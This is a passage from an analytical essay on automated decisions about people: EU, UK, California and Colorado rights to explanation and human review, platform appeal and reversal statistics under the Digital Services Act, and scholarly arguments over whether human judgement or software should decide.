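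In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in case C-203/22 that a company must describe the procedure it actually used to make an automated decision, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Merely sending the algorithm isn't enough, and it could be appropriate to explain how different data would have changed the result (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

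Suppose the pass mark is 60 and CK scores 52, after losing 10 points for a missed payment. If the agency tells her she would have passed without it, she knows what to check, and can have the entry corrected if it belongs to someone else with her name. The full formula might be less useful to her. But several different changes might each have been enough for her to pass, and a company that mentions only one may choose the one she is least able to dispute.

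If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. Californians will have a weaker right. From January 2027, a business will have to explain on request how the software reached a significant decision about them, but it won't have to reveal trade secrets, according to National Law Review's *California Finalizes Groundbreaking Regulations on AI, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity* (2025).

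CK knew that the phone company had refused her, but the 150 amber candidates whose applications nobody opened would probably have heard only that the vacancy was filled. California and Colorado will both require a notice before a business uses the software, and Colorado will require a second within 30 days of an adverse decision. According to ZwillGen, a law firm, the second notice must explain the software's role and how a rejected applicant can find out the system's name, its developer and the sources of the data.

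Platforms in the EU have to give reasons when they restrict someone's post, but people who report other users' posts may never learn the outcome. Between April 2024 and July 2025, HateAid, a German organisation that helps victims of online abuse, reported 301 items that its lawyers considered illegal. HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025) records that YouTube acknowledged every report but sent no decision on 48% of them in 2024 and 34% in 2025. YouTube also offered no way to complain about its decisions on reported comments. HateAid chose the items by hand, so these percentages may not hold for reports in general.

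### Does a person have to read the complaint?

EU users can complain to a platform about its decision free of charge. Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires qualified staff to supervise the handling of complaints, and platforms may not decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means". HateAid reads this as a complete ban on automated answers.

Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that staff can supervise a complaint-handling system without looking at every complaint. They cite one of the law's recitals, the explanatory text before the articles, which requires human review of complaint-handling *systems*. Their reading fits the word "supervision" in Article 20(6) well, but that article concerns decisions, and a recital can't override an article.

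They also argue that reviewing every complaint is impractical, but the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 suggest otherwise. Maynard adds up the reported figures in a blog post, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, and finds 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. At two minutes each, those complaints would take 1.5 million hours, or about 1,500 full-time reviewers across all the platforms. Facebook alone had 15,000 moderators worldwide when Griffin and Stallman wrote.

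Griffin and Stallman's argument about quality is better. They would have a smaller, better-trained staff study samples of decisions and correct the system, because overworked moderators tend to approve whatever the software decided. People who lose a whole account could still talk to a person, with exceptions for cases such as spam. Sampling should reduce future mistakes, but it does nothing for a user whose wrongly removed post isn't in the sample.

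Users can't easily tell whether anyone has read their complaint. In 2024 TikTok answered 76% of HateAid's complaints in exactly 30 minutes. X answered 88% within an hour, though it claims that people oversee every complaint. HateAid suspects that both companies used automation. TikTok's timing is odd, but software could have delayed a person's answer until 30 minutes had passed. Pascal Arimont, a Member of the European Parliament, cited HateAid's report in January 2026 when he asked the European Commission how it enforces Article 20(6).

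### Why a 30% reversal rate isn't a 30% error rate

In the first two years of the EU's Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

Like the success rate of appeals against insurance denials, the 30% figure covers only the decisions that people challenged. People who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, so the share of all moderation decisions that are wrong is probably well below 30%. But some people with good cases give up, and the platform may wrongly reject the appeals of others.

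Maynard reports that TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025, or about 7.1 million. But it sent the EU 169 million statements about restrictions in the same period, so the reversals equal roughly 4% of its restrictions.

That 4% is still higher than the 2.4% rate of wrongful removals that TikTok's claimed precision implies, even though the 2.4% includes removals nobody appealed. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because some complaints are about posts that TikTok left up and Maynard counts partial reversals. Even so, the gap is a reason to doubt that TikTok's accuracy test reflects ordinary use.

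The Commission's 30% figure also combines appeals against decisions by software with appeals against decisions by human moderators, so it can't show which of them makes more mistakes.

Reversal rates vary widely between companies. In the second half of 2025, YouTube reversed its decision in 9.6% of complaints and the online shop SHEIN in 93.5%. A low rate could mean that a platform makes few mistakes or that it rarely corrects them. Under the DSA, a platform can temporarily stop processing complaints from someone who often submits "manifestly unfounded" ones. YouTube also reported about 1.5 million suspensions of this kind.

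In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own rules rather than the law. So in most appeals, the company that wrote and applied the rule also decides whether it made a mistake.

### Winning by default

Users who lose their complaint can go to an independent dispute body, but few do. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms decided.

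One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, covers six platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and charges users nothing. It asks the platform for the disputed material and checks whether the platform followed its own rules. If nothing arrives within 30 days, it can issue a *default decision* in the user's favour without judging the case. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* gives these totals for April 2025 to March 2026.

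| Decision | Number |
|---|---|
| For the user by default | 7,378 |
| For the user after reviewing the material | 1,714 |
| For the platform after reviewing the material | 1,193 |

Users won 88% of all these decisions but 59% of those the Centre made after seeing the material. Only the 59% is evidence of whether the platforms were right, because the 88% includes default decisions. Maynard's data don't separate default decisions, so the finding that platforms lost 85.5% of out-of-court disputes probably has the same problem. Even the 59% isn't an error rate for moderation, because it covers only people who persisted after the platform's decision.

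Account suspensions produced the most defaults. People sent the Centre more than 14,000 requests about them, and over 5,000 were eligible. Platforms supplied the relevant material in fewer than 150 of the eligible cases, or under 3%. The Centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it could review.

Nobody knows whether 35% would hold for the rest. The true share of wrongful suspensions would be higher if platforms found it easiest to supply material when they had a strong case, and lower if many of the other accounts were fakes.

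Meta supplied the material in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible cases about Facebook and Instagram. Platforms sometimes told the Centre that they couldn't find the post that led to the suspension, or sent something of little use, such as the user's profile description. If a platform really can't find the post, its own staff can't properly reconsider the suspension either.

A user who wins by default, after an average wait of 65 days, may still not get the account back. The Centre's decisions aren't binding, though platforms must engage with the process in good faith. The Centre doesn't consistently hear whether platforms have complied with its decisions.

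Some users get a remedy. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 after Facebook removed an artistic nude that followed its rules on blurring. Meta restored it in March 2026, after the Centre ruled against the removal. Three campaign groups brought more than 1,000 disputes about hateful posts that platforms had left up and won most of them, but the Centre learned of only a handful of cases in which a platform acted on its decision.

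Other bodies can be worse at reaching decisions. HateAid took eleven cases to ADROIT in Malta and got no decisions. RTR, an Austrian body, decided one of fourteen cases.

### What people can demand outside social media

The DSA covers decisions by online platforms, whether software or a person made them. If software refuses someone a loan or a job, they have to rely on other laws, and their rights depend heavily on where they live.

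In the EU, Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets a person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest a significant decision that a company made entirely by automated means. This applies when the automated decision was necessary for a contract or the person consented to it. If a specific law authorises the automation instead, that law must contain its own safeguards.

Britain's version, Article 22C, covers all solely automated significant decisions that use personal data. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* requires the organisation to tell people about the decision, hear their side, let them contest it and provide human intervention. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, these rights apply only from 5 February 2026.

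The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), still a draft, says that whoever reviews a decision should see the original data, consider any new evidence and have authority to change the result. The organisation has a month to act on a request for review, or three if the case is complex. Spot checks don't count, because the person affected by the decision has to be able to start the review themselves.

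Californians will be able to opt out of having software make significant decisions about them, which in effect lets them demand in advance that a person decide. But a business can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can reverse the decision. According to National Law Review, the reviewer must consider the information submitted by the person appealing.

The opt-out has a large exception for hiring, which leaves out many of the people for whom human review would matter most. An employer needn't offer the opt-out if it uses the software only to assess whether applicants can do the job and the software doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Applicants can then get a notice and an explanation, but they have no right under these rules to have a person look at their application.

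After an adverse decision, Colorado's SB 26-189 lets people correct wrong data and ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer that rejects thousands of applicants a week could argue that reviewing them all isn't reasonable. The law, which replaced an earlier AI law that never took effect, gives no right to opt out, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act* (2026). It also excludes content moderation that doesn't materially influence a decision about, for example, a job or a loan, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026).

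| Law | What triggers the right | What the person can get | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | A platform restricts a post or account, or rejects a report | Reasons, a free complaint and outside review | Tens of millions of complaints every six months |
| EU GDPR | A solely automated significant decision | An explanation and, in most cases, human intervention | Court cases, but companies needn't publish totals |
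| UK Article 22C | A solely automated significant decision | An explanation and human intervention | In force since February 2026, with no duty to publish totals |
| California | A significant decision without human involvement | Notice, an explanation and often an opt-out or human appeal | None before 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado | Software materially influences an adverse decision about, for example, work, housing or credit | Notice, reasons, correction and human review where commercially reasonable | None before 1 January 2027 |

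Colorado's law could still take effect later than planned because xAI is challenging it in court, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). People whose rights a company ignores can't sue under the law, so they will need the state attorney general to act. Violations can cost up to $20,000 each, but until 2030 a company usually gets 60 days to fix the problem first, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

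Colorado has one advantage over the other American, British and EU rules on loans and jobs. Its right to human review applies if software materially influenced the result, even if a person made the final decision. Under the other rules, a company that has a person properly consider each case beforehand doesn't have to offer a human review afterwards. That is reasonable if the first review was real, but a rejected applicant can't see whether the manager spent five minutes or three seconds on their file. If the employer insists that it was five minutes, the applicant has to prove otherwise before getting any appeal.

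### Review before the decision or appeal after it?

Appeals use reviewers' time efficiently because people who object to a decision identify the cases worth checking. Suppose all 500 errors in the earlier example of 10,000 cases went against the person affected. Reviewers spent 83 hours carefully checking the 1,000 most uncertain cases beforehand and fixed 180 errors.

Now suppose nobody reviews decisions beforehand, but 10% of the 500 wronged people appeal, as do 1% of the other 9,500. That makes 145 appeals, which take about 12 hours at five minutes each. If the reviewer corrects 80% of the errors, 40 people win. Appeals fix more errors per hour than review beforehand, but the wrong decisions still stand for 460 people. If half of the wronged people appealed, 200 would win, slightly more than review beforehand helped, and the appeals would take about 29 hours.

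Even with excellent reviewers, the number of decisions reversed depends mostly on how many people appeal, and the company has a lot of influence over that. HateAid found that Facebook users needed at least 15 clicks to report an illegal threat under the DSA, but only five to report it under Facebook's own rules. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal its denials.

The example assumes that reviewers catch more errors on appeal because the appellant can add facts. A claimant in Michigan could produce payslips that the investigator didn't have, showing when they had earned their wages. A reviewer who sees the case beforehand usually has only the file. But someone who doesn't know why they were refused can't tell which facts to send, so good explanations also make appeals more accurate.

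The main reason to have a person review a decision before it takes effect is that appeals take time. If a platform wrongly hides a comment and restores it the next day, the user has lost little. But an appeal can't return a flat that the landlord has since let to someone else, or two months' income lost while an account was suspended. Companies should therefore use their limited human review on decisions that are hard to undo, even if the software assigns them a fairly high confidence score.

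Platforms can also delay a decision's effect. A taxi app company that suspects a driver of fraud could explain why and give the driver three days to reply before closing the account. If passengers might lose money during that time, the company could freeze the account for those three days and have a person read the driver's reply before making the closure permanent.

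## What is lost when no person judges the case?

If a person reads a driver's reply before an app closes the driver's account, they may catch a mistake. Some critics of automation think the company owes the driver that attention even if its software makes fewer mistakes than any manager would. They object to how the company treats the driver, so better accuracy doesn't answer their objection. Supporters of automation often reply that people don't give each other that attention either.

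### Treating someone as an individual

One care scheme used software to work out who qualified for a state-funded caregiver, and an assessor had to record whether the applicant had any foot problems. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, report that one assessor answered no because the applicant was an amputee. The software could apply its rule correctly to that answer and still defeat the rule's purpose.

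A better form would fix that problem, but it wouldn't answer the objection Binns (2022) raises in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*. Binns argues that defenders of human judgement often rely on an idea of *individual justice*, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. He concludes that only human judgement can meaningfully provide this. A model trained on past cases can only generalise from them, so if justice sometimes requires individual assessment, even a perfectly accurate model can't provide it. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, objects to predictive tools in court on similar grounds, because their authority comes from patterns in a population, while the law is supposed to evaluate the person.

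The legal scholar Frederick Schauer doubts that anyone can make a fully individual decision. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain his view with an insurer that charges more for red sports cars because they have more accidents. A skilled driver objects, so the insurer fits a device that records how the car moves, then lowers the driver's price. But the insurer can interpret the recording only by comparing it with other drivers' recordings, so it is still judging the driver by comparison, though a more detailed one. A bank manager who meets a loan applicant and finds them trustworthy is also generalising from other people the manager has met.

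Schauer is right about predictions, because nobody can estimate what a stranger will do without evidence about other people. His argument is weaker when the question is what someone did and whether they had a good excuse. A person can also notice a fact that nobody thought to ask about, such as an amputation, and consider what the rule was for. That is a more modest role than Binns gives human judgement, but it would matter even if software were better at ordinary cases.

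However, the discretion that lets an official bend a rule for an amputee also lets them bend it for a friend. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, accepts that AI could in theory make low-level officials more consistent, but worries that AI's opacity and odd correlations threaten the principle of judging people individually.

### Reasons that somebody can defend

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan show that a criterion can predict well and still be a foolish basis for a decision. In their example, a coach picks a running team by shoe colour. The only local shop sells small sizes in red and large sizes in blue, and runners with bigger feet happen to be faster. The coach gets a fast team and applies the rule consistently, but couldn't justify rejecting a runner for wearing red shoes.

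A criterion can also be unfair even if it is sensibly connected to the outcome. Someone whose spouse has died may run short of money and become more likely to claim on their car insurance after a minor accident. Many American states limit insurers' use of events like this because customers aren't to blame for them. A programmer can easily leave bereavement out of a model, but a person first has to see that it shouldn't count, because removing it wouldn't make the model more accurate.

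The objection behind both examples is that anyone with power over another person's job, home or freedom should be able to justify how they use it. A common reply is that people are black boxes too, since nobody can look inside a recruiter's head. But the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg writes that institutions demand reasons "precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to bias and error". They want a justification that others can examine, and don't expect an accurate report of what happened in the official's brain.

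In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, Strandburg (2019) points out that large organisations divide decisions among people who set goals, people who turn the goals into criteria and people who apply the criteria to cases. Each group needs explanations from the others. If nobody can follow how a model reaches its results, it is harder to tell whether its criteria will work in unusual cases.

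Having a person apply the rule doesn't guarantee that anyone will listen to them. Viana Ferguson, a former Facebook moderator, reviewed a photo that showed a Black child in a white family. The caption said that a home needs a pet, but there was no animal in the picture. Narayanan (2025) reports in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that Ferguson couldn't persuade her manager to remove the photo, apparently because no rule covered an insult that depended on the picture and caption together. She could explain what was wrong with it but had no authority to remove it herself.

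Automation can also make it unclear who made a rule. In *Technological Due Process*, Danielle Citron explains that American administrative law lets the public take part when an agency makes a rule, and gives a person notice and a hearing when the agency applies it to them. Automated systems combine these two steps. A programmer who turns a vague policy into exact code may end up making policy without public participation, notice or a hearing.

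Defenders of automation have two good replies. The first is that people often invent their reasons after deciding, whereas an auditor can test software by changing one fact in a case and seeing whether the result changes. Strandburg herself thinks organisations can explain a great deal about a tool's design and use even if the model is hard to interpret. The second reply is that governments do many things to people without giving reasons. Aziz Huq, an American legal scholar, gives the examples of police stops and the US Supreme Court's refusals to hear appeals.

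Even an invented reason can be useful if somebody stands by it and has to treat later cases accordingly. A manager who tells a rejected applicant that she needs a driving licence will have to explain himself if he later hires someone without one.

Language models make this harder to check because they can easily write plausible reasons. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) describes Nevada's plan to have generative AI draft rulings on unemployment claims. The tool would analyse the hearing transcript and other evidence and recommend a result, and a human referee would sign the ruling or revise it. The state hoped to cut the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes. At 250 words a minute, a referee can read 1,250 words in that time, while an hour-long hearing might produce 9,000. A referee who had heard the case in person might still be able to defend the ruling,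 but one who hadn't would be signing reasons that were not their own and that perhaps no person had formed.

### What is wrong with deciding by prediction?

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) criticises predictive optimisation, which means using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. The term doesn't cover Robodebt, because it applied a fixed rule, or a classifier that learns to copy moderators' decisions.

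The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 possible examples. They studied eight closely, including HireVue's hiring software, Upstart's loans and a Facebook tool that looks for users at risk of suicide, and concluded that all eight share the same seven flaws. The examples in the table are theirs, but the answers in the last two columns are interpretations.

| Flaw | Example | Do human deciders share it? | Would it remain if the predictions were accurate? |
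|---|---|---|---|
| A good prediction leads to a bad decision | A college offers help to a student who is dropping out only to move to another city | Yes, but a person can ask why the student is leaving | Yes |
| The software predicts the wrong thing | A court wants to know about future crimes, but the data record arrests | Yes | Yes |
| The data come from different conditions | Courts use a risk tool where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its data | Yes, if experience elsewhere misleads them | No |
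| People's lives are hard to predict | A formula with two facts nearly matched COMPAS, which had 137 | Yes, and untrained people matched COMPAS too | No |
| Errors affect groups unequally | COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones | Yes | Yes, unless the predictions were perfect |
| Proper appeals use up the savings | Dutch parents whom software wrongly accused of fraud couldn't challenge the data | Partly, since a person can hear objections before deciding | Partly, since fewer people would need to appeal |
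| People change their behaviour to suit the score | A proposed score for kidney transplants gave patients a reason to neglect their kidneys | Yes | Yes, since the score could be right about every patient |

Human deciders share most of these flaws, so the list alone is a weak argument for giving decisions back to them. Wang and colleagues argue instead that the systems fail by the standards developers use to sell them, which are accuracy, fairness and efficiency. They want developers to justify each system before anyone uses it, instead of leaving critics to prove harm afterwards. They called such systems "presumptively illegitimate" in their 2023 draft, while in the abstract of the 2024 journal version they wrote that the flaws cause predictive optimisation to "fail on its own terms".

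The evidence is uneven. For Upstart, six of the seven entries rest on partial or circumstantial evidence. The researchers attribute such gaps largely to companies' secrecy and a lack of published research. The eight systems may also not be typical, because the researchers chose them partly for the severity of their consequences.

Some of their alternatives don't involve a person judging the case. One is to choose at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Another is to use simple published categories. Their example of driving licences shows why such categories can be better than an accurate score. An imaginary American state replaces its minimum driving age of 16 with a prediction of each teenager's accident risk. It expects 15% fewer accidents among teenage drivers while licensing 10% more of them. But families can no longer tell when a child will be able to drive, so they can't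 plan to buy a car or move somewhere without a school bus. The age limit considers only a teenager's birthday, but everyone can understand it and plan around it. Families lose that predictable rule, and a human examiner with wide discretion wouldn't restore it.

### Can a language model exercise judgement?

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the early chatbot ELIZA, distinguished deciding, a calculation that a computer can do, from choosing, which requires judgement. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith similarly distinguished *reckoning* from *judgement* in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Reckoning is the calculation at which computers excel, while judgement also involves ethical commitment and responsibility for how one acts.

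Language models weaken any version of this argument that depends on what computers can't do. The classifiers that removed the Al-Shifa video took no account of its caption. A current language model can read the caption, infer that the user was condemning the attack, and explain why a warning screen would be better than removal, even if no programmer listed that consideration in advance.

But Weizenbaum also thought there were things computers ought not to do even if they could, and making them more capable doesn't answer that objection. Smith's idea of commitment is harder to test. A language model can write equally fluent rulings for and against the same claimant, so its fluency isn't evidence that it is committed to either. Barristers can also argue both sides of a case, and nobody concludes that they lack judgement, but they can be disciplined for misleading a court and have reputations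 to lose.

Many people's jobs also leave them little room for judgement. Facebook's moderators were "paid to follow orders, not think", in a phrase that Narayanan quotes. Replacing such a moderator with software may lose very little that Smith would call judgement, because the employer had already removed it.

### The case for letting software decide

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. New York's judges differ in leniency, so whether a defendant goes to jail can depend partly on who is on duty, which has nothing to do with the defendant. That is a serious problem for anyone who values human judgement for treating people as individuals.

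Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that flaws in human judgement don't by themselves make machines an improvement, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. This is a fair warning against judging software by accuracy alone, but it is less persuasive as a defence of officials who don't have time to weigh those considerations.

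*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) tests four possible grounds for such a right: overall accuracy, a person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for reasoned and individual consideration, and wider harm to society. Huq concludes that none of them justifies a general right. He thinks that if a tool is flawed, people deserve a better one. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would also have to respect due process, privacy and equality.

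In passages that Cary Coglianese quotes in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Huq argues that human judgement can harm dignity, because it can be humiliating to have a powerful stranger examine one's failings, perhaps in a hurry or with dislike. Some people might prefer a machine that can't look down on them. This is plausible for someone claiming benefits, but avoiding the meeting doesn't help a person who wants to be heard.

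Coglianese expects that people may one day demand machine decisions. He points to eBay's automated system for settling disputes, whose users are apparently more likely to return to the site than customers who never have a dispute. That comparison could mislead, because people who trade often are more likely both to have a dispute and to come back.

Insisting on human decisions can lead to worse results. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using software that was very good at finding defective water pipes and returned to human choices, which found them much less often.

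But Huq makes a large exception for decisions that call for moral judgement, and for those where no measurable quantity captures what matters, such as when nobody can measure job performance well. He would keep machines out of these decisions, which include whether war footage should stay online and may include much hiring. He also wrote mainly about American governments, so his argument doesn't settle what a private platform owes its users.

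Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the right in Article 22 of the GDPR has failed, whether its purpose is accuracy or dignity. He draws a different lesson from Huq's, and wants the law to support human involvement before, after and above the individual decision. People would then have more say over the rules and more ways to challenge results, though a result might still take effect before any person had considered the particular case.

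### Which objections could better software meet?

Software could address the objections about missing facts and inconsistency by reading evidence that doesn't fit a form, treating similar cases alike and showing which facts affected the result. It could also estimate whether an offer of help would work instead of only predicting who will fail, a change that Liu and colleagues have studied. A better model would not be enough for this, since developers may also have to run experiments and wait years for the outcomes, as Wang and colleagues note.

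Organisations would have to meet the objection about reasons. They could name someone who must defend the criteria and has the power to change them, and they could pay for proper appeals. Narayanan explains that they resist because people cost money, and saving money was a major reason to automate. He describes vendors that promise full automation and then, when errors appear, point to small print requiring a human always to make the final decision.

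Goals are also hard to specify in advance. In 1959 the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that administrators can't rank their values in the abstract, and discover what they care about only by choosing between actual policies. Narayanan thinks this is a serious weakness of algorithmic decisions, which need an explicit goal from the start. If nobody at a company reads individual cases, its managers may never find out that they disagree with their own rule. Reading a regular sample of cases might be enough for them to find out.

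No software can provide a person who considers the case and takes responsibility for the answer. If Binns is right, justice sometimes requires such a person, however good the software becomes. The need is weakest for decisions like blocking a card payment, where the bank usually bears most of the cost of fraud and few customers would want a hearing. It is much stronger when a decision accuses someone of wrongdoing or takes away their liberty or income. A driver accused of fraud may reasonably want to answer to somebody who can believe them, and neither software nor a manager who clicks "confirm" after three seconds gives them that chance.
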